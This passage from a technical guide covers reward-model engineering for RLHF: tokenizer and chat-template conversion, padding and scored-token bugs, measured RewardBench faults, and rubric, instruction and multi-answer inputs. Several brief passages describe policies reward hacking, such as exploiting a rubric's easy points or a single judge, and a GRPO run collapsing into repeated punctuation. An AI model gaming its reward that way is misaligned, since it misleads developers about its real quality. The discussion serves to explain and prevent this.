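A reward model from a different family than the policy usually has a different tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens and gives each one an ID number from the model's vocabulary. The policy might write "x = 12" as tokens 87, 284 and 1065, while in the reward model's vocabulary those numbers stand for "the", a bracket and part of a Korean word. If the training code passes the IDs across unchanged, the reward model scores meaningless text, often without any error message.

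The training code therefore needs to convert each answer:

1. Decode the policy's tokens into text and remove its special tokens.
2. Put the original prompt and the answer into the reward model's chat template, the pattern of special tokens that marks each speaker's turn.
3. Encode the result with the reward model's tokenizer.
4. Read the reward at the last token of the new sequence and assign it to the policy's original answer.

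The policy's tokens and the reward model's tokens don't need to line up, because the reward applies to the whole answer. The KL penalty isn't affected, since it compares the policy with a frozen copy that has the same tokenizer. But the reward model's sequence may contain more tokens than the policy's. If it exceeds the reward model's length limit, the code may cut off the end of the answer, which is where the reward model normally outputs the score.

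The value function is harder to convert. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that it predicts the final reward at every token of a partly written answer. The policy's tokenizer determines those tokens, so the builder can't simply start the value function from a reward model that uses a different tokenizer. OpenAI started its value function from a reward model when the tokenizers matched. When they don't, the builder can start it from the policy's SFT model or use GRPO, which doesn't need a value function.

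Malik and colleagues used only reward models with the policy's tokenizer because they considered different tokenizers too complicated to implement. Their results therefore don't show how well a Qwen-based reward model would train a Llama-based policy. Razin and colleagues did mix model families, training Pythia policies against reward models built from Llama and Gemma.

The second step may be necessary even with a shared tokenizer, because two models with the same vocabulary can have different chat templates. A simple test is to score 100 finished answers with both the reinforcement-learning code and the script used to evaluate the reward model. The scores should agree apart from small rounding differences.

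### Refreshing the reward model on the policy's answers

A reward model can also become mismatched with the policy during training, because the policy's answers change. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* that each update affects the answers collected next, so errors in the feedback can carry over into later training.

OpenAI's summarisation team sent large batches of comparisons to its labellers and retrained its models on all the data collected so far. For *Llama 2*, Meta similarly collected new comparisons every week, using its latest chat models to write the answers before each new round of training. It warned that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on answers unlike those it was trained on. Meta eventually had 1.4 million comparisons of its own, but it kept public preference data in the training data because it saw no harm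 from it and thought it might help prevent reward hacking.

Razin and colleagues trained five reward models, and the results show how much the policy's own answers can help. For some prompts in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, they replaced the answers with ones from the initial policy.

| Prompts with the policy's own answers | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
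|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |

All five reward models started from the policy's SFT model. When the training data included none of the policy's answers, accuracy on those answers was less than nine points above chance, so a shared starting checkpoint doesn't make up for unsuitable data. Raising the share of the policy's answers in the training data from 75% to 100% improved accuracy on them by only 0.4 points and lowered accuracy on other answers by 10.2 points. Adding new comparisons to the old ones therefore seems better than replacing them, especially as the policy may later write answers unlike its early ones.

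Developers usually keep the reward model fixed during each round of policy training, so that the policy has a stable target, and refresh the reward model between rounds. The new version may give higher or lower scores overall, so comparing old and new training curves would be misleading. In its summarisation work, OpenAI shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. Developers can do the same with a fixed set of answers after each refresh. This keeps the average constant, but the spread of the scores may still change.

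For the maths tutor, much of the new data needs no human labels. The builder can sample 16 answers to each of several thousand questions, check the final results against an answer key, and pair correct answers with wrong ones. People still have to compare the explanations. The builder should set aside about 1,000 pairs before each round of PPO and collect another 1,000 from the trained policy afterwards. If the reward model's accuracy is around 66%, the difference in accuracy between the two sets has a standard error of about 2 points, so a fall of 5 points would be a good reason to retrain. Each of Malik and colleagues' PPO runs took 768 GPU-hours, so a 64-GPU-hour epoch of reward-model training would add less than a tenth to the compute for each round.

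## Turning a labelled pair into token sequences

Each comparison, whether from people or an answer key, enters the reward model as two lists of token IDs. Software does most of the conversion, and mistakes in it rarely produce an error message. The loss still falls and the scores still look reasonable even if the scalar head reads the wrong token or many answers are cut off before the end.

### One comparison, from record to token IDs

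A stored record has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Suppose the prompt is "What is better than ugly?" and a rater preferred "Beautiful." to "Beautiful is better than ugly." *Gotchas in Tokenizer Behavior Every Developer Should Know* (2025) lists the token IDs that Qwen 2.5 0.5B uses for these words, so we can follow this pair through every step.

The software turns the record into two conversations that share the question and differ only in the reply. Each conversation is a list of messages, and each message has a role: system for general directions to the model, user for the person, and assistant for the model's reply. The software uses the chat template to format each conversation as a single string, then uses the tokenizer to convert the string to IDs. The two sequences usually differ in length, so the software adds padding tokens to the shorter one.

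With the template of Qwen 2.5 0.5B Instruct, the pair becomes:

```
Chosen:    S Q 151644 77091 198 46518 13 151645 198 151643 151643 151643 151643
Rejected:  S Q 151644 77091 198 46518 374 2664 1091 27261 13 151645 198
```

S stands for the 21 tokens of a system message and Q for the 11 tokens of the turn containing the question. Both sequences have the same S and the same Q.

| ID | Meaning |
|---|---|
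| 151644 | Marker that opens a turn |
| 77091 | The word "assistant", which names the speaker |
| 198 | Line break |
| 46518 and 13 | "Beautiful" and the full stop |
| 374, 2664, 1091, 27261 | "is", "better", "than", "ugly", each with the space before it |
| 151645 | Marker that closes a turn, which is also this model's EOS token |
| 151643 | Padding |

The chosen sequence has 39 real tokens and the rejected one has 43. The scalar head gives each sequence one score, at its last real token.

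Only two of the 39 tokens in the chosen sequence come from the answer. The record contained no system message, so the template added its own. The last real token is a line break rather than the EOS token, because this template puts a line break after every turn.

### Choosing and applying the template

An instruct model should normally keep the template it was trained with, because it has already learned what the template's markers mean. Two models can need different templates even if they were built on the same pretrained model, as Mistral 7B Instruct and Zephyr 7B were. These two mark the speakers differently, and according to Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates*, either would do drastically worse with the wrong markers.

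Training libraries differ in whether they apply the chat template automatically. TRL, Hugging Face's post-training library, does so if the records contain messages with roles, according to its *Reward Modeling* documentation. If the records contain plain strings, TRL joins the prompt to the answer and tokenizes the result. For OpenRLHF, another open-source library, the example command in *Supervised & Preference Training (SFT / RM / DPO)* turns the template on with a flag. A builder who gives TRL plain strings, or forgets the flag in OpenRLHF, could train an instruct model on text without its usual markers.

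A pretrained model may have no template. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a function that copies one from another model. The function also adds any missing special tokens to the vocabulary, sets the EOS token to match, and enlarges the table of embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. The new tokens' embeddings are untrained, and the model can't learn them from the preference data if the builder uses low-rank adaptation and leaves the embeddings frozen. The scalar head must also be trained, and TRL's documentation tells builders to mark it for full training.

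Ordinary words can mark the parts of the input as well as special tokens can. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts, using Pythia models. They followed OpenAI's format, which labels the forum, title and post in plain text and ends with "TL;DR:", which marks a summary on Reddit. Pretraining data already contains text like this. Spaces still matter, because a word with a space before it is a different token from the same word without one. Huang and colleagues left no space after "TL;DR:" and put one at the start of every summary.

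Once the builder has a template, there are several ways to apply it wrongly:

- **Doubled start token.** Many models expect a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. If the software applies the template and then tokenizes the text with the default settings, it may add a second one. *Gotchas in Tokenizer Behavior Every Developer Should Know* shows this happening with Aya Expanse 8B, and irvingjr, in *duplicated bos_token when using apply_chat_template with Tokenizer*, reports it from ordinary training code. The solution is to tokenize inside the template function or to turn off the automatic special tokens.
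- **Missing start token.** Qwen 2.5 has no BOS token, and Phi-3 mini has one but doesn't use it. A builder should therefore copy what the model's own template produces and not add a BOS token on principle.
- **Missing EOS token.** Tokenizing plain text usually doesn't add one. Some templates don't either: the one for DBRX Instruct ends with a closing marker that is not the model's EOS token.
- **Separate templates for the prompt and the answer.** The Qwen 2.5 template adds a system message to any conversation that lacks one. Applying it to the answer alone would put a second system message in the middle of the sequence.
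- **An extra opening marker.** Software for generating text adds a marker at the end to start the assistant's turn. In a finished conversation, that marker would come after the answer, and the reward model would read its score there.

Default system messages can also change without warning. The template for Llama 3.2 1B Instruct inserts the current date, so the same pair gives different token sequences when tokenized on different days. *Gotchas in Tokenizer Behavior Every Developer Should Know*, published on 18 April 2025, shows an example in which the system message contains "18 Apr 2025". The change probably has little effect on the score, but the builder can easily prevent it by fixing the date.

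Raters judge an answer in context, so the sequence should include the system prompt and earlier turns that they saw. If a student asks for a proof and then writes "now do it without calculus", the last message alone doesn't show which answer is better. TRL accepts whole conversations. The format in *Reward Modelling*, a page from the documentation of the Axolotl training library, holds only a system prompt, one question and a pair of answers, so a builder would have to convert longer conversations or leave them out. If the reward model was trained with the system prompt in its input, the policy's system prompt should also be in that input during reinforcement learning. Adding a rubric or a rival answer is a bigger change, because it alters the task the reward model learns.

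### Cutting or dropping long examples

Every training run has a maximum sequence length. TRL defaults to 1,024 tokens and drops the whole pair if either sequence is longer. OpenRLHF's example command allows 8,192.

Dropping overlong pairs leaves the remaining ones intact but changes the mix of data. Suppose a quarter of the maths tutor's worked solutions exceed 1,024 tokens, and the lengths of the two solutions in a pair are independent. Dropping every pair that contains an overlong solution then removes 1 − 0.75² ≈ 44% of the pairs. The remaining solutions are all fairly short, so the reward model isn't trained on the long solutions that the policy may learn to write.

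Cutting sequences to the length limit keeps more pairs but damages them. A cut at the end removes the EOS token and often the final result, which may be the only difference between a correct solution and a wrong one. A cut at the start removes part of the question, and a different amount from each sequence. With a limit of 1,024, a chosen sequence of 1,030 tokens loses 6 tokens and a rejected sequence of 1,200 loses 176. The two answers then follow different prompts, so the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores no longer cancels.

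Huang and colleagues shortened only the Reddit post and kept the summaries whole. If a post and its labels came to more than 512 tokens, they removed the last paragraph. In one case, this cut the prompt from 519 tokens to 449, which is more than necessary but leaves no sentence unfinished. The same approach would suit a tutor that reads long textbook passages, but it would work badly for word problems, where the last paragraph often contains the question.

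A truncated sequence may lack an EOS token even when the tokenizer is set to add one. In Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, the RewardBench team describes checking the token IDs for a public Mistral-based reward model. The team had told the tokenizer to add an EOS token, but some sequences had lost their last tokens and ended mid-text.

### Padding and the token that gets the score

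Padding has to go on the left for generation, because new tokens must directly follow the prompt. Reward-model training usually pads on the right, as the code in Hugging Face's *Data collators* does for preference pairs. An attention mask, a list of ones and zeros, marks the real tokens so that the model can ignore the padding.

If the software handles the attention mask properly, the side on which sequences are padded hardly matters. Huang and colleagues trained their reward models with right padding and used them in PPO with left padding. The switch changed the average score of their 6.9B model by about 0.0005.

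Finding the right token to score has caused more trouble. Software has used at least three rules:

| Rule for the scored token | Where it appears | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The token just before the first padding token | Huang and colleagues' code | An earlier turn ends with a token that has the padding ID |
| Count the tokens that aren't padding, and go to that position | Older Transformers code | The padding is on the left |
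| The rightmost token that isn't padding | Current Transformers code | The EOS token has the padding ID, so the rule skips it |

The counting rule fails on the example pair if padding is added on the left. The chosen sequence then starts with four padding tokens, and its 39 real tokens occupy positions 5 to 43. The rule picks position 39, which holds the line break after the word "assistant", just before the answer starts. A left-to-right model can't use later tokens, so the chosen answer would get the same score whatever it contained. The rejected sequence has no padding, so the rule would score it correctly.

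Rocketknight1 (2025) replaced the rule across most of the Transformers library in *Fix how we compute the final non-padding token for ForSequenceClassification models*, but the BioGPT model kept it until June 2026. Sun describes the result as "silently wrong logits and loss" in *Fix left-padding token selection in `BioGptForSequenceClassification`*. Anyone using an older version of the library, or code copied from one, could still have the problem.

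The current Hugging Face (2025) code, written to handle padding on either side, finds the token to score by comparing each token's ID with the padding ID, not by using the attention mask. Many models have no padding token, and for these TRL uses the EOS token as padding. The code then treats the final EOS token as padding too, so the reward is computed from the token before it.

This doesn't make training fail, because the head learns to score whatever token it gets. But the hidden state before the EOS token doesn't depend on whether the EOS token is there. A response cut off by the length limit after "so the answer is 12" therefore gets the same score as one that the policy finished at that point. A separate padding token solves this. For Qwen 2.5, the padding ID in the example, 151643, differs from the instruct model's EOS ID but matches the pretrained model's, so changing only the starting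 checkpoint can introduce the fault.

Using the same ID for the padding and EOS tokens does more harm when training the policy. Huang and colleagues advise against it because code that removes padding from the SFT loss would also remove the EOS token. The policy would then never learn to stop, which they warn could worsen RLHF's tendency to produce long answers.

Using the attention mask to identify padding avoids confusion when the padding token shares its ID with another special token. Qwen3, for example, uses 151643 for both, which led another part of Transformers to warn wrongly about right padding. Hugging Face's *Fix false positive right-padding warning for decoder-only models in pipeline* prevents the false warning by checking the mask first.

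### Scores at the wrong token

A reward model trained to give its score at one token also produces numbers at every other token, but they mean little. For a summary ending "leave me alone?", Huang and colleagues report a score of 0.65 at the EOS token, 0.24 at the question mark and −1.83 at "alone". Scores at ordinary tokens were almost always negative in all their reward models. Reading the score one position off therefore changes it noticeably, and reading it two positions off could rank a good answer below a bad one.

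Such an error can easily occur between reward-model training and PPO. The Qwen 2.5 template ends with a line break, so the current Transformers rule trains the head on that line break. But the policy stops at the EOS token and doesn't write the line break. If the PPO code passes the policy's tokens directly to the reward model, the head reads the EOS token, where it was never trained. Reapplying the template to the answer restores the line break, and the builder has to do this anyway when the policy and reward model use different tokenizers.

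If a reward model learned to give its score at the EOS token, an answer without that token has no proper score. Huang and colleagues believe that OpenAI gave such answers a fixed score of −1, and they did the same. This also discourages the policy from writing past the length limit. OpenAI could have used another token for the score, and Huang and colleagues mention a report that its later systems read the reward at a special token made for the purpose.

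Giving unfinished answers a fixed score of −1 makes sense only if the builder knows where zero is, and the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine that. Like OpenAI, Huang and colleagues set zero at the average score of the human-written summaries, but individual scores still varied widely. In one example from their paper, the human-written summary scored −1.66 and the SFT model's scored −3.42, so an unfinished answer would have scored higher than both. A fixed score below those of nearly all finished answers would be safer. TRL can also keep scores near zero by adding a term to the training loss, with a recommended weight of 0.01.

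### Measured faults in RewardBench

The RewardBench team began investigating after a user got three different accuracies from one reward model by changing only the batch size, the number of sequences processed at once. On the UltraFeedback test set, accuracy was 42.9% with a batch size of 1, 47.6% with 2 and 48.0% with 3.

The model came from Peking University's Beaver project and scores cost, meaning how harmful an answer is. The instability is a real problem, but an accuracy below 50% is expected because a good answer should get a low cost. UltraFeedback mostly tests qualities other than harm, which helps explain why the result is close to chance.

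The user had also run the model without its chat template. The team repeated the test on 985 prompts with and without the right template. It also tried padding on the left and turning off truncation.

| Template | Preprocessing | Accuracy, batch size 1 | Accuracy, batch size 5 | Average score of chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Original | 43.1% | 47.7% | 2.64 |
| Wrong | Changed | 46.6% | 46.7% | 2.68 |
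| Right | Changed | 45.2% | 45.6% | 3.61 |

Increasing the batch size from 1 to 5 changed the result by a net 45 prompts with the original preprocessing. The average scores barely changed, so most of the affected pairs were probably near-ties. The two preprocessing changes removed most of the variation, but the team made them together, so we can't tell whether truncation or padding caused it.

The wrong template lowered the average score of chosen answers by 0.93 and of rejected answers by 1.00. Most of this shift cancels in a comparison of two answers, so accuracy barely changed, and a builder who checked only accuracy would have missed the mistake. But a safety filter that blocked every answer with a cost above 3 would let many more through after a shift of almost one point. The average gap between chosen and rejected answers also shrank from 0.16 to 0.09, which would affect calibration.

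Even with a correct implementation, a reward model's accuracy can vary with batch size. A strong model scored 76.4% with a batch size of 1 and 77.6% with 20, while an older OpenAssistant model went from 59.0% to 60.0%. The strong model's average margin was three times as wide, yet its accuracy changed just as much, which doesn't fit Interconnects' suggestion that models with wider margins should be less sensitive to such noise. The likely cause is rounding, because the order in which computers add low-precision numbers depends on the batch size. Higher precision reduced the variation but didn't remove it.

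The team considers an error of 1 to 3% unavoidable for most accuracy results. That is larger than many gaps between starting checkpoints, such as the half-point difference between the Qwen and Llama models on RewardBench 2. Anyone comparing checkpoints should at least use the same batch size, precision and padding for all of them.

The investigation also found faults unrelated to rounding. A reward model built on DeBERTa, an older kind of language model, produced scores ranging from −1.98 to −2.74 for five copies of the same text in one batch. Another model produced −1.1133 all five times. The DeBERTa code didn't handle batches properly and gave no warning. Many public reward models also had a head with several outputs instead of one, so it was unclear which number was the reward. TRL now sets the number of outputs to one automatically.

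### A template test from robotics

In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect from a chat template, using a scorer with no reward training. They showed language models videos of robots, stated in the prompt that the robot completes a certain task, and asked whether this was true. The score was the log probability of "True" as the next token. This score should rise as the robot makes progress, so they measured its rank correlation with the order of the video frames, where 1 is perfect.

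| Model | Robot | Plain prompt | With chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Two-armed YAM | 0.947 | 0.269 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Franka | 0.943 | 0.528 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | One-armed YAM | 0.946 | 0.703 |
| Molmo2 8B | Average of the three | 0.652 | 0.523 |

The average for Qwen3-VL fell from 0.945 with the plain prompt to 0.500 with a chat template. The plain prompt ends with "The answer is:", so "True" or "False" is the natural next word. A chat template ends the user's turn and starts a reply, which could begin in many other ways. This difference may explain much of the drop, although Chen and colleagues didn't test that.

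This is poor evidence against using a chat template for an ordinary reward model. A scalar head doesn't depend on which word comes next, and training on thousands of templated pairs teaches the model to judge answers in that format. The result is more relevant to methods that read probabilities from an untrained model, including the check for agency and communion words that a builder can run on candidate checkpoints. A builder running that check should try both formats to see whether the difference between two candidates appears in each.

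### Grouping comparisons by prompt

The two sequences of a pair have to be in the same batch, because the loss is computed from both scores. TRL puts all the chosen answers first and all the rejected ones after them. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.collate_fn* alternates them. Either works, but the loss function has to match the order used. If it splits an alternating batch of two pairs in half, it compares the chosen answer to one prompt with the chosen answer to another, and the loss no longer reflects the labels.

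When raters rank nine answers, each answer appears in eight of the 36 pairs, so shuffling the pairs through the dataset would update the model on every answer eight times per epoch. The 36 pairs also contain less information than 36 independent yes-or-no labels, because nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, which take about 18.5 bits to record rather than 36. Both facts help to explain why InstructGPT's reward model overfitted on shuffled pairs.

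The InstructGPT team's solution was to average the loss over all the pairs from one prompt. With nine answers to a prompt, each answer then contributes to one update per epoch, and that update reflects all eight of its comparisons. This also saves compute, because the model runs on nine sequences instead of the 72 needed to score 36 pairs separately. The drawback is that all nine sequences, along with everything the software stores for the update, have to fit in memory together or be processed in parts.

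TRL's standard record holds a single pair, and TRL shuffles the records by default, so a builder who converts rankings into pairs recreates the problem. This could easily happen with the maths tutor's data. If 8 of the 16 answers to a question are correct, pairing every correct answer with every wrong one gives 64 pairs, with each answer in eight of them. Using each answer only once avoids the repetition but leaves 8 pairs and loses the other 56 comparisons. A builder who wants all 64 needs code that processes the question's answers as a group.

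However the pairs are batched, all the pairs from one prompt should go into the same data split. Otherwise the validation set contains answers the model has already trained on, which hides overfitting.

### Checks to run before training

A builder can do all of these in an afternoon with a few hundred pairs:

1. Convert ten pairs back into text with the special tokens visible, including the longest pair and one with several turns, and read them.
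2. Confirm that the two sequences in each pair are identical up to the start of the answer.
3. Count the BOS and EOS tokens, and compare the result with the publisher's own template.
4. Print the ID and position of the scored token. It should be the same kind of token in every sequence, and the same one that the PPO code will use.
5. Score one answer alone, then five copies of it in a batch, then the same answer beside a much longer one with padding on each side. Differences in the third decimal place are normal, and a difference of 0.5 is a fault.
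6. Remove the EOS token from some finished answers. If the scores don't change at all, the head is probably reading the token before it.
7. Count how many pairs the length limit removes or shortens, and check whether they are mostly long solutions or hard questions.
8. Set the learning rate and number of epochs by hand. TRL's defaults are 1 × 10⁻⁴ and three epochs, and that learning rate is five times the one that did badly in the Allen Institute's sweep. OpenRLHF's example uses 9 × 10⁻⁶ and one epoch.

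## Instructions, rubrics and rival answers in the input

The chat template marks who is speaking but contains no instruction to score the answer. A builder can add one, along with criteria for a good answer, a reference answer, or other candidate answers. These additions can make the reward model more accurate, but they also lengthen the input, and the score can then depend on them as well as on the quality of the answer.

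### A scoring instruction

A new scalar head starts with random weights, so the comparisons have to teach the model both that it is scoring and how to score. Xue (2025), in *PIRA*, tried to make this easier by putting an instruction before the question and answer:

r(x, y | t) = head(h([t; x; y]))

Here t is the instruction, x is the prompt, y is the answer, and h is the hidden state after the model has read all three in that order. Both answers in a pair get the same instruction, and training uses the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Because the instruction comes first, it can affect the hidden state at every later token.

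A language model wrote the ten instructions, and people reviewed them. One is to judge whether the response fulfils the user's intent, and another is to judge whether its reasoning is coherent. During training, PIRA assigns each pair one of the ten at random. When scoring, it averages the rewards over several instructions and several random versions of the head, made with dropout, which switches off a random share of the head's values.

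The table shows how each part changed the accuracy of a reward model built from Llama 3 8B. HH-cleaned is a cleaned version of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and SHP is a set of preferences from Reddit.

| Input and averaging | HH-cleaned | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 64.3 | 67.2 |
| With a scoring instruction | 73.0 | 69.2 |
| Average over 4 instructions | 73.9 | 69.5 |
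| Average over 4 instructions and 4 versions of the head | 75.1 | 70.2 |
| Average over 6 instructions and 12 versions of the head | 75.5 | 70.5 |

The instruction alone accounts for 8.7 of the 11.2 points gained on HH-cleaned. Averaging over six instructions takes six times as much compute, because the model has to reread the question and answer after each one. Twelve versions of the head add only about 7% to the running time, since the large model runs once. In a separate test on HH-cleaned, going from one instruction to six raised accuracy by 1.2 points, so most builders would do better to use one instruction and put the extra compute elsewhere.

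HH-cleaned is an unusually favourable case. On UltraFeedback, the full method raised the Llama model's accuracy by only 1.8 points, from 67.5 to 69.3. Even on HH-cleaned, the gain was 13.6 points for Qwen 2.5 7B but only 2.0 for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The method helped most when labels were scarce. It raised accuracy by 9 points when trained on 500 examples of the original Anthropic data, and by less when trained on 10,000 or more.

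Xue's starting models appear to be pretrained versions, judging by names such as Mistral 7B v0.1, and none had more than 13 billion parameters. Instruct models already do better as starting checkpoints, so an instruction in the input might help them less. Xue's training settings may also have enlarged the instruction's effect. Xue used low-rank adaptation with a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ for the language model, which may have left its hidden states close to their original values. If so, the wording of the input would matter more than in a fully trained reward model.

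It is also unclear how far the model follows the instructions. One instruction is to write a short paragraph on each of the answer's strengths, weaknesses and risks, which a scalar head can't do. Xue didn't test an unrelated text of the same length, which would be a useful control.

Xue also trained a policy with PPO, using Qwen 2.5 1.5B for both the policy and the reward model. A reward model built from Qwen 2.5 7B served as the gold reward. With the ordinary reward model, the KL divergence rose sharply, and the gold reward rose at first, then fell. With PIRA, the KL divergence stayed bounded and the gold reward kept rising. The KL penalty was only 0.0005, a hundredth of the one in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, so this was a demanding test. But PIRA's averaging was also on, so we can't tell how much the instruction contributed. The gold reward model was also fairly small.

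*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) writes the whole input as a scoring task. Its prompt describes the model as an expert evaluator, lists the criteria, gives the conversation and the answer, explains a scale from 1 to 9, and ends with "Score:". There is no scalar head. The reward is the average of the nine digits, weighted by the probability the model gives to each as the next token:

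r(x, y) = 1 · P("1") + 2 · P("2") + … + 9 · P("9")

If the model gives one answer a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, the reward is 7.4. Another answer with an 80% chance of a 7 and a 20% chance of an 8 gets 7.2. Taking only the most likely digit would give both answers a 7, and such ties lowered accuracy by 8.7 to 17.5 points. The method needs one pass per answer, as a scalar head does. On the same 32B model, training with its loss scored 1.1 to 2.1 points higher than training with the Bradley-Terry loss.

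### Rubrics and written principles

People prefer answers for different reasons. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the most popular comment on some Reddit forums is the funniest, while on Stack Exchange's mathematics site it tends to be the most correct. A reward model trained on plain preferences has to infer which reason applies. If the input names a principle, such as "accuracy of information", the model only has to predict whether the answer satisfies it.

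To get such data, the team started with comments that more than 7,000 annotators had written on answers. The team used DeepSeek V3 to list the principles in each comment, mark whether the answer satisfied them, and cite the supporting words. It then kept a principle only if all of an answer's annotators had commented on it in similar terms. This reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, with 1,414 distinct wordings. Three people checked a sample, and a majority of them agreed with the extracted principle and verdict 89% of the time.

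Wang and colleagues report that reward models trained this way can outperform Bradley-Terry models trained on matched data. Their best scores were 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench, which both mostly test correctness. Users can also change the principle without retraining the model. RewardAnything, which *AdaPRA* (2026) describes as a close relative of its own method, also takes new principles as part of the input.

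A rubric is a list of such criteria for one prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual way to turn one into a reward:

r(x, y) = w₁ · s₁ + w₂ · s₂ + … + w_K · s_K

where s is the answer's score on a criterion and w is that criterion's weight. Suppose a rubric for the maths tutor gives 5 points for a correct result and 2 each for showing the steps, checking the result and using a friendly tone. A wrong solution that does the last three gets 6 points, while a bare correct result gets 5. A policy could therefore raise its reward by collecting the easy points. The builder could prevent this by giving no points at all to a solution with a wrong result.

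The alternative is to put the whole rubric in the input and ask for one verdict. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3 8B. One writes a rubric from the prompt, and the other uses it to compare two answers. Their method, Rubric-ARM, rewards both copies when the verdict matches the human preference. The table gives average accuracy over ten sets of comparisons.

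| Judge | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without a rubric | 64.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a rubric from GPT-4.1-mini | 71.3 |
| Qwen3 8B writing and using its own rubrics, untrained | 58.9 |
| Rubric-RM, an earlier 8B system trained on example rubrics and verdicts | 70.1 |
| Rubric-ARM | 74.8 |

The first two rows come closest to isolating the effect of a rubric, although the second also had help from another model. Nearly half of the 6.4-point gain comes from precise instruction following, where accuracy rose from 13.2 to 42.5, but accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 89.6 to 79.6. Rubrics therefore seem most useful when a prompt contains requirements that a judge might overlook. In one example, a user describes the suffering caused by wars, then asks whether a thumb war is violent. One judge without a rubric preferred an answer about armed conflict. The Rubric-ARM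 judge, whose rubric required the answer to address thumb wars, chose correctly.

Rubrics can improve a policy too, though the size of the gain depends on the measure. In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), training Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct with one baseline type of rubric raised its score on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot test, from 17.3 to 24.0. The length-corrected score rose only from 16.7 to 18.8, so longer answers probably account for much of the gain. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which studies reward hacking with rubrics, uses one model to score answers during training and another to evaluate the finished policy. A builder should do the same, because a policy that has learned to exploit one judge may still score well with that judge.

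### Reference answers

A reward model can compare the policy's answer with a reference answer included in the input. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) gives its reward model the question, a rule and both answers, and the model estimates the probability that the policy's answer is better than the reference. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this reward has a natural midpoint, since a probability of 50% means the model rates the two answers as equally good.

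Every training prompt needs a good reference answer. If the policy improves until nearly all its answers beat the reference, the reward variance will shrink and learning will slow. Another risk is that POLAR prefers answers worded like the reference. A program can already check the maths tutor's final results, so a reference would be more useful for judging its explanations, provided the training data includes good explanations that differ from the reference.

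### One answer, two answers or a list

The main reason to put rival answers in the input is to let the model compare them directly. Including them changes what the score means and how many times the model has to run.

| Input | Advantage | Main faults | Runs to choose among 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | The score doesn't depend on the other candidates | The model can't compare answers directly | 16 |
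| Two answers | Direct comparison | Order effects and inconsistent rankings | 240, for every pair in both orders |
| All the answers | Direct comparison, with the prompt read only once | Order effects, long inputs, and scores that depend on the group | 1 |

A reward model that scores one answer at a time can give absolute scores, but only if its training gives those scores an absolute meaning. Training on yes-or-no principles or labels such as "good" and "bad" can do this, but Bradley-Terry training can't. Scoring answers separately also always produces a consistent ranking. If answer A scores higher than answer B, and B scores higher than answer C, A must score higher than C.

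A model that compares two answers at a time can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which leaves no winner. People's judgements contain such cycles too. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, combined about 94,000 human comparisons of answers to questions about videos into 57,998 links between answers. They had to remove 22% of the links to get rid of the cycles.

Direct comparison doesn't always make a reward model more accurate. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports that, of two 27B reward models trained by DeepSeek, the one that scores single answers averaged 64.3 on three benchmarks and the one that compares pairs averaged 62.9. Xu and colleagues reduce the number of runs that paired scoring needs by comparing every new answer with the same baseline answer from the policy. Scoring sixteen answers, with each pair run in both orders, then takes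 32 runs instead of 240.

When Meta trained Llama 3's reward model in 2024, it put each prompt and several answers to it in one sequence, with the answers in random order. Meta did this to make training more efficient and reported no loss of accuracy compared with putting each answer in a separate sequence.

Yang and colleagues use this format for scoring as well as training. Their input is a prompt followed by all the answers, with a special separator token between them. The head gives a score at the last token of each answer, and the loss treats the scores as a choice among N options:

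loss = −log[exp(r_best) / (exp(r₁) + … + exp(r_N))]

With two answers, this loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, but each score can depend on the answers earlier in the sequence. Later answers can therefore be compared with more of the others, and the first with none, so Yang and colleagues shuffled the answers during training.

Yang and colleagues trained vision-language models of about 4 billion parameters on 73,000 examples, once with all the answers to a prompt listed in one input and once with a single answer per input. With Molmo2 4B as the base model, average accuracy over six benchmarks was 64.8 with the list and 54.0 with single answers. With Qwen3-VL 4B, the difference was much smaller, 65.1 against 63.0. For four answers to a question about a video, the list took about a quarter of the time, because the model read the video once instead of four times. The time saving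 was smaller for images, and would probably be smaller still for short text prompts, where the answers make up most of the input. Accuracy was measured with up to four answers, so it may be lower for a list of 16.

They also used both kinds of reward model to train Molmo2 4B with GRPO. The policy's win rate on WildVision, a test of open-ended questions about images, rose by 5.6 points with the list reward model and by 1.2 with the single-answer one. One of the single-answer runs collapsed into repeating exclamation marks, and in another the hallucination rate rose from 39.6% to 52.1%. However, the list run used a KL penalty of 0.05, while these single-answer runs used 0.02, which makes reward hacking easier. A run with a penalty of 0.5 and a lower learning rate had fewer hallucinations but still scored below the original model on WildVision. The list reward model may well train a better policy,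 but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the input format from that of the training settings.

### Order effects

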